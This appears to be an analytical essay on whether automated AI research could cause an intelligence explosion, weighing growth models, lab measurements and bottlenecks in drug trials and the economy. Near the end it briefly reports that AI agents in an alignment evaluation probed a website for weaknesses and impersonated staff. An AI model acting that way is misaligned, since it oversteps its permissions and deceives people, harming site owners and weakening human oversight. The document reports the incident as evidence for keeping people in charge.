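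The near-frontier experiments in Whitfill and Wu's second model are harder to replace. Davidson points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's total AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments in 2025 than ten years earlier. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. A skeptic can reply that some discoveries need large models. Experiments on OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, probably couldn't have led to today's reasoning models, however many were run, because the model was too weak. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest software gains appear only at scale supports this reply.

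Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a thousand times as much research labor would make software progress 10 to 32 times faster, so the ceiling would matter mainly later. He estimates a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### A company with fifty years in every year

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* is a thought experiment that compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of labor.

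| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | A typical mix at a leading AI company | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

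NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after automating its research, with 200,000 AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people. Each researcher has 50 years of thinking time per calendar year, but the company has no more compute than NormalCorp.

SlowCorp would presumably achieve much less than NormalCorp. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's entire output. If taking labor away slows progress at least tenfold, adding a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold, and the post's best guess is twentyfold. Someone who expects SlowCorp to struggle but AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why extra labor stops helping at exactly the level that human companies happen to have. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could make the same comparison,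 with a human company in the place of AutomatedCorp.

However, this may be because AI companies already balance spending on chips against salaries, and moving far from that balance could hurt more in one direction than it helps in the other. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the wheat, while a hundred times the usual water would add little. The post argues that the compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, so there can't be just one narrow range in which both compute and labor are useful. But the number of near-frontier experiments didn't grow with it, so this doesn't answer a skeptic who considers those experiments the bottleneck.

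If near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck, AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models. It might train them with 1,000 times less compute so that it could run many experiments at close to full size. That reduction is equivalent to losing a little over four years of software progress, which AutomatedCorp would make up in under three months at 20 times the normal pace.

SlowCorp might also be less handicapped than it first seems. It has 625,000 chips per researcher but only a week to use them, less time than a large training run normally takes. However, a company that had always worked under these conditions would have developed different methods. The tenfold gap is a guess, and the argument depends only on consistency. Someone who thinks NormalCorp would achieve three times as much as SlowCorp should expect AutomatedCorp to be roughly three times as fast as NormalCorp.

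### Dividing research among millions of agents

The thought experiment allows for a steep parallelization penalty, but it assumes that AutomatedCorp's researchers think differently enough from one another to find the best ideas. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that growth models are too optimistic about dividing up research. With λ at 0.75, for example, a million times as many researchers would at first make progress about 32,000 times faster, compressing a century of progress into little more than a day.

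Trammell thinks that with today's tools, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test possible improvements, and each round depends on the last. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once, but someone would have to build it first.

He uses the term "parallelization technology" for the tools and methods that let a group divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. If there are more researchers than these methods can handle, hiring more people or running more copies of an AI doesn't help until the methods improve.

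AI research has at least two such limits. Some training calculations must wait for earlier ones, so more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't shorten each one. Researchers also have to come up with different plans, learn from one another's results and decide which directions to pursue. They can't avoid this by trying every possible model, because even if each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter model could only be 0 or 1, there would be too many models to store, let alone test.

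Whether automation leads to an explosion depends partly on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, Trammell's model gives the usual explosion. If it improves more slowly than their number grows but faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

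Because AI agents can share knowledge easily, Trammell expects a large one-time improvement when they take over from human researchers. But he considers it a severe limitation that today's copies of an AI think so much alike, since a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he says nobody has measured one of the quantities that determine when it would happen. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and finding the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Earlier experiments with teams of agents don't show where that point is, because they used a fixed amount of compute and far fewer agents.

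### Cheaper AI workers and more capable ones

Trammell and Davidson mainly consider what happens once AI can do all AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the period before that, when people still do some of the tasks. In the model, AI can improve by becoming more efficient, so the same chips do more work on tasks it can already do, or by becoming capable of more tasks.

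A software intelligence explosion requires AI both to become cheaper and to learn new tasks. If AI only becomes cheaper, the tasks that people still do eventually limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. Without lower costs, learning new tasks only spreads the same chips across more work, so the total amount of AI labor doesn't grow.

Tadepalli derives two ratios, both of which must be above 1:

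efficiency return = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research labor

capability return = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research labor)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. When it is harder for one task to replace another, AI has to take over the remaining tasks faster.

For the first ratio, Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. These correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, which give a ratio of 1.07. At that ratio, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain the loop requires.

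The second ratio relies on METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The best models' horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. The ratio is 3.45, so AI seems to be learning new tasks more than fast enough.

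Both ratios are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew possible values for the inputs 200,000 times. An explosion occurred in 49% of the draws, but Tadepalli doesn't treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

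Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of about ten. With the effect of cheaper chips removed, Roodman's figures for the falling price of AI suggest an almost ninefold yearly gain in efficiency, which would raise the efficiency return to about 2.5. But some of that gain comes from using more compute to train small models, so it wouldn't continue at the same pace with a fixed number of chips.

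The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, progress could stall even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. Two other simplifications could make the model underestimate progress. It treats AI with better judgment than any human researcher as only more efficient at the same task, and it leaves out the possibility that AI takes over research completely.

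### How much AI research AI now does

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Claude wrote over 90% of the code Anthropic added in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing.

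Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, they divided the work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. Anthropic's models supplied the ratings, and the company hasn't published the list of tasks, so outsiders can't check the result.

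In OpenAI's research organization, agents' total running time was below people's working time before June 2026. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In June 2026, the median researcher generated 56 times as much output with agents as in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

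The agents still need a lot of help. OpenAI reports that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Success rates rose between January and July, but people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI nevertheless says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

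Independent tests also found that agents are better at carrying out research than at deciding what to do. Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave leading agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the agents did the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original researchers scored the agents' work 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Two papers are a very small sample, and the models were older than today's best, but Epoch AI's October test of whether AI could do its staff's research found the same weakness in open-ended work.

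Compute is already limiting some of this research. OpenAI's researchers are each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's compute has also grown a lot since then, so the increase isn't all due to agents. In August, new security rules restricted experiments with its Astra model. The chips assigned to that work fell by 59% within a week, and researchers used about 85% of the freed capacity for other models. They would probably not have found new uses for the chips so quickly if they had been short of ideas to test.

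### Much more work, about twice the progress

After examining Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, METR estimated how much AI had sped up AI research. Its staff studied internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

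Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. But the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

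The rate of progress has nearly doubled before without much help from AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the time companies began developing reasoning models. A single productive line of research can therefore have an effect as large as the one METR measured, so it is hard to tell how much of the latest doubling is due to AI.

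The amount of work AI does has grown much faster than progress. In a note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa examined an earlier Anthropic figure, an eightfold rise in code per engineer. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other tasks is 1, eight times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. On the same assumptions, the later 45-fold rise would make them about 6.7 times as productive.

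If coding and other tasks had to rise in fixed proportion, even doubling code output would have required coding to take no time at all. The eightfold rise means that the proportion isn't fixed, or that much of the extra code has little value. A commenter on Kwa's note explains that the extra code could have little value if engineers test ideas faster but still find good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

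A 6.7-fold gain in researchers' productivity wouldn't make research 6.7 times faster, because experiments still take compute. For that gain, Davidson's formula gives software progress 1.7 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 0.5, 2.2 times if it is 0.71, and 2.6 times if it is 1. Based on OpenAI's agent hours, total research labor is about four times human labor if an agent's hour counts as a person's. The formula then gives software progress 1.6 to 2 times as fast over the same range of elasticities.

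METR's estimate covers progress from compute as well as software. If compute directly accounts for about 41% of progress, as Ho's estimates suggest, and its contribution hasn't changed, software must now be improving about 2.7 times as fast for total progress to double. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times for total progress corresponds to 1.5 to 4.4 times for software. The results so far therefore fit every elasticity from 0.5 to 1. People who expect bottlenecks make almost the same predictions for this stage as people who expect an explosion. Their predictions differ widely only once AI supplies hundreds of times as much research labor as people do.

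According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz writes that extending the trend puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. Limited compute could still slow this down. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assume that software progress depends on compute for experiments, so slower growth in compute would slow AI progress proportionally. An acceleration without faster growth in training compute is some evidence against such a tight link, although companies may have increased their compute for experiments.

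The next few years should make the elasticity easier to estimate. An elasticity of 0.5 would limit software progress to twice the pace that human researchers alone could reach with the same compute. If software progress settled at four or five times its old pace while compute grew as before, an elasticity that low would be very hard to defend. If agents' working time grew another hundredfold and progress hardly changed, Davidson's range of 0.83 to 1 would look too high, unless the agents were merely repeating one another's work.

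## What has happened in science and the economy

AI companies can test most of their ideas about AI inside a data center. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, builders for permits and concrete, and lawyers for courts. Amodei sorts the obstacles that intelligence meets outside the computer into five kinds:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and machines take a certain time to react, and people take time to answer. Many experiments also have to run in sequence.
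- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by building a bigger particle accelerator sooner.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three stars orbiting one another, tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until a forecast is useless.
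- Constraints from humans. These include laws, habits and the behavior of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimeter before it becomes unreliable.

Chaos is a good example of why greater intelligence can sometimes help only a little. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring the starting conditions twice as accurately then makes the forecast useful for two more days, and measuring them a thousand times as accurately adds only about 20 days.

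Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, but never around physical laws. AI could design instruments that collect the missing data, for example, or help a government simplify its rules for trials.

He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He bases this on his view that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year. Most of these discoveries, he thinks, are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often.

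One of Amodei's reasons is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another is that many of the discoveries could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

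This looks easier in hindsight than it was. In the 1980s biologists had no way of knowing which of thousands of odd features of bacteria would matter, and they had few genomes to compare. A scientist's first discovery also attracts money and staff, which makes a second one more likely. Still, 25 years is a long time, and an AI system that has read the whole literature may not need to be a genius to notice a neglected finding. Even Amodei is very skeptical that a century of biology could fit into one year, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time.

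### Does adoption set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give human constraints much more weight than Amodei does. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan based on their joint work, separates the invention of a method from the products that use it, the first users of those products, and the slow adaptation of everyone else. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Buying more Nvidia chips speeds up only invention.

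Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan expects AI's effects to unfold over decades. A model that succeeds in most tests may still fail too often to sell as a product, which is why self-driving cars took decades to go from early demonstrations to paid driverless rides. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity. Owners gained little from replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor, and much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

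Narayanan and Kapoor also point to an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours involved it. Generative AI has spread faster than personal computers did, but those computers cost thousands of dollars, while anyone can try a chatbot for free.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI a continuation of earlier technologies. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system might work out a new layout for the factory, and could then write the software and train the staff.

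Slow adoption would matter even more if it also slowed invention. Developers learn from how people use their products, so they might not be able to build each generation of AI until the previous one is in wide use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines this argument and mentions one way developers might avoid the delay. They can train a model on coding without waiting for customers, and a superhuman coder might pick up general skills, such as planning, that let it learn other work with little feedback. The recent acceleration at Anthropic shows that a company can speed up progress largely through its own use of AI. But METR measured that acceleration on well-defined tasks, which are the easiest to train on without customers.

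In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor extend their view to AI systems that improve themselves. Many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A better model doesn't change the law on who may prescribe medicine, for instance. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits should lie outside the system. Their argument holds for AI that changes only itself, but Amodei's claim is about AI that also changes the outside world, by making some animal experiments or clinical trials unnecessary.

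The two sides' forecasts also cover different periods. Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists, so slow adoption of weaker models doesn't refute him. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's and decline to predict what comes after it.

### From proofs to proteins

Only two of Amodei's five limits, complexity and physical laws, significantly constrain mathematics. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof, which helps explain why AI has advanced fastest in that field.

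Protein design depends more on the physical world. A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, folded into a particular shape. Drug designers often want a small protein that sticks to a target in the body, such as a molecule that drives inflammation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose language models could design such proteins by reasoning and writing code.

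The protein company Onava made and tested 322 designs. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. GPT-6.2 had designed the shapes, but specialized models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, though on a different set of targets.

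The average combines very different results for individual targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 of the 35 successes for one target, IL-17A, and only one for another, TrkA. If Onava tested equal numbers for all five targets, the success rates were about 28% and 1.6%. By the formula for repeated attempts, a laboratory would then need to make about seven designs for IL-17A and about 150 for TrkA to have a 90% chance of at least one success.

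More compute could produce millions of designs, but laboratories would still have to make and test the promising ones. Better ranking would help more, since it would put the few good designs near the top. Laboratories can test hundreds of designs side by side, so a low success rate adds more expense than delay.

The models did much better when they started from antibodies that already worked. They made 182 new versions of six small antibodies by redesigning the binding loops, and 70% bound to the target. Of 272 altered fragments of antibodies already used as medicines, 66% still bound.

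Computer tests are faster, and in one of them 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. But when OpenAI described an earlier protein project with Retro Biosciences, it wrote that such tests are often of limited value because a better score may not mean a more useful protein. Even when a protein binds in the laboratory, researchers still have to find out whether it binds only to its target, stays stable, has the intended effect and is safe.

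### Rentosertib and Amdahl's law

Testing in people takes much longer. In September 2026, the first patient in a Phase 3 trial took rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Regulators usually rely on these large trials when deciding whether to approve a drug. Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed rentosertib, calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. One of the company's AI programs identified the protein TNIK as a target, and another designed a molecule to block it.

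About 5 million people have idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and half of patients die within two to four years of diagnosis, according to Respiratory Therapy. Existing drugs slow the lung scarring but can't reverse it. In a 12-week Phase 2a trial, patients who took 60 milligrams of rentosertib once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 milliliters more at the end than at the start, Insilico Medicine reports. But the trial divided 71 patients into four groups, so only about 18 took that dose. *AI Meets IPF* notes that several other drugs for this disease have failed in late trials over the past decade. The Phase 3 trial will enroll 320 patients at 47 centers in China, and its lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well.

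According to the timeline in *A Watershed Moment for AI Drug Discovery*, finding the target and designing the molecule took about 18 months and $2.6 million, and the first trial in people began in November 2021. Approval between September 2029 and September 2030 would come 94 to 106 months after the trial began, so the whole process would take 112 to 124 months, not counting any gap between design and the trial. Discovery and design would make up 15 to 16% of that time, which is the share *s* in Amdahl's formula.

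| Change | Years from start to approval | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 to 10.3 | 1 |
| Discovery and design are instant | 7.8 to 8.8 | 1.2 |
| No wait between the Phase 2a and Phase 3 trials | 7.2 to 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Everything after design takes half as long | 5.4 to 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Everything after design takes one year | 2.5 | 4 |
| Everything after design takes one year, and discovery and design are instant | 1 | 9 to 10 |

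Instant discovery would therefore bring the next drug like rentosertib to patients only a year and a half sooner. AI had already shortened discovery. If that stage would have taken four years without AI, the company saved two and a half years out of roughly twelve.

Much of the remaining time isn't spent waiting on biology. Patients in the Phase 2a trial took the drug for 12 weeks, but the trial lasted almost a year, and another 26 months passed before Phase 3 began. That wait was longer than discovery and design took. The company spent part of it meeting regulators in China, the United States and Europe. AI could prepare the documents for such meetings in hours, but it can't make the regulators read them faster.

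In China, Insilico skipped Phase 2b, the stage that usually tests a drug's dose and benefit in more patients, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. This saves time, but the company starts its largest trial with less evidence that the drug works.

Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that have only small benefits. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, and doctors need large studies to detect such a small effect. A drug with twice the effect generally needs a trial with only a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. For drugs that work very well, he expects the whole process to take about a year.

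At that speed, discovery would no longer be a small part of the total time. In the table, instant discovery makes the process only 1.2 times faster if trials stay as they are, but 2.5 times faster if everything after design takes a year. The vaccines are a favorable case, though, because COVID spread so quickly that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the groups. Lung scarring develops over years, so researchers would need time to show that even an excellent drug has a lasting benefit.

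AI could also produce more drugs without speeding up any of them. A hundred trials the size of rentosertib's would need 32,000 patients, less than 1% of the people who have the disease, but also a hundred times the doctors and money. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials is approved. If AI doubled that share by finding better candidates, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. One drug in Phase 3 isn't enough to tell whether AI can do this.

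### AI in the economic statistics

National statistics show what companies spend on AI much more clearly than what they get from it. Spending on AI data centers, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the boom, according to Epoch AI. This figure measures spending on compute, so a data center adds the same amount whether its chips are used to discover medicines or sit idle.

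Isabel Juniewicz and colleagues at Epoch AI argue that official statistics have been understating US economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but pays other companies to make them, mostly in Asia, and the statistics miss most of the income that Nvidia generates at home. The gap could widen to 2 points by 2028, which is about as much as the US economy normally grows in a year. Even so, this growth would come from selling chips, so it wouldn't show that the people who rent the chips have become more productive.

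A survey is more direct evidence of use. In August 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos published answers from 1,106 employed Americans, and one in five said that AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor. Given the sample size, the true share is probably within two or three percentage points of 20%. But that share doesn't measure how much work moved. If each of these people gave AI one hour of such work a week, the total would be only about 0.5% of all working hours.

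Effects of that size are hard to find in productivity data. The amount of AI use in the 2024 survey implied that labor productivity had risen by between 0.1% and 0.9%. The US economy usually grows by more than that in six months, and its growth can vary by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons. AI use has grown since 2024, but as the Solow paradox showed, a technology can be widely used for years before its benefits appear in the statistics.

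Employment is no easier to interpret. A company that stops hiring junior programmers may have given their work to AI, but it may also be saving money for data centers or correcting for hiring too many people a few years earlier. If AI does replace some workers, cheaper products may create jobs elsewhere that nobody connects with AI.

Companies choose whether to adopt AI, whereas military governments assigned refugees to counties in West Germany. Well-managed companies that were already growing may adopt AI first. If so, part of the difference between companies with and without AI would be due to good management rather than AI.

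Even a perfect estimate of AI's effect wouldn't show how much of it came from computing power, because since 2023 companies have gained more chips, better models, lower prices and more experienced staff at the same time. An experiment could isolate the effect of computing power. For example, a large company could give some offices ten times as many agents as others, all running the same model, and measure how much more work those offices finish. Without such tests, modest growth today is compatible with both a low limit on growth and explosive growth later, because people still do many of the tasks that delay the rest.

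### Limits that people choose

People can also decide not to use AI, or not to let others use it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, but only to a limited group of trusted organizations. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, with the filters for dangerous biology questions turned off, a version of the model scored higher on three of four biology knowledge tests than any model SecureBio had tested before. It was also very good at carrying out protein-design work. The same skills could help someone design a medicine or a dangerous pathogen, so developers have the most reason to restrict AI in the field where Amodei hopes for the largest benefits.

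On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level of its framework for dangerous abilities. Defenders can use such a model to find and repair flaws, but attackers could use it to exploit them, so OpenAI needs stronger safeguards before it can offer the model widely.

Other limits come from doubts about whether an AI system can safely act alone. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* discloses that in October 2026, AI agents in an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. The agents didn't reach any private data, but such an incident gives a bank good reason to keep a person in charge of payments.

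Human review then becomes the slow step. If checking an agent's work takes 5% of the time a person would have needed to do it, even an infinitely fast agent makes the job at most 20 times faster. If checking takes 20%, the limit is five times. AI also creates new things to check. Epoch AI found that US adults could identify images from recent AI models only 54% of the time, close to guessing. An insurer that used to accept a photo of a dented car may therefore have to send someone to look at it.

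People can relax these limits faster than they can change biology. A bank can let agents make small payments on their own for a few months and then raise the amount, or it can withdraw permission in an afternoon. Either way, the bank most needs evidence that the agents are reliable, and more chips provide that evidence only if someone uses the chips for testing.

### Would the same limits hold back more people?

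All five of Amodei's limits also apply to a larger population. A hundred million more biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow. They couldn't predict chaotic systems any further ahead than AI could, and their drugs would have to pass the same trials.

Extra people can do physical work, buy products and volunteer for trials. Existing laws and institutions also cover them. A new doctor, for example, can get a license, sign a contract, buy insurance and go to prison for fraud. Lawmakers would have to decide how each of these should work for an AI system, or which person should be responsible for it.

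A bad doctor harms their own patients, but other doctors can go on working. Copies of an AI model share its faults, so a regulator who finds a serious fault may have to stop every copy at once. Identical copies can also make approval easier, because a regulator that approves a model for a task approves every copy of it, while medical boards have to examine each new doctor separately.

Brain-computer links raise fewer questions about who is responsible, because a person still makes the decisions. But the implant has to go through clinical trials, as rentosertib does, and after approval a surgeon has to operate on each user. An AI developer can replace every copy of a model overnight, whereas a company that invents better electrodes has to test them in patients again and persuade existing users to have another operation.
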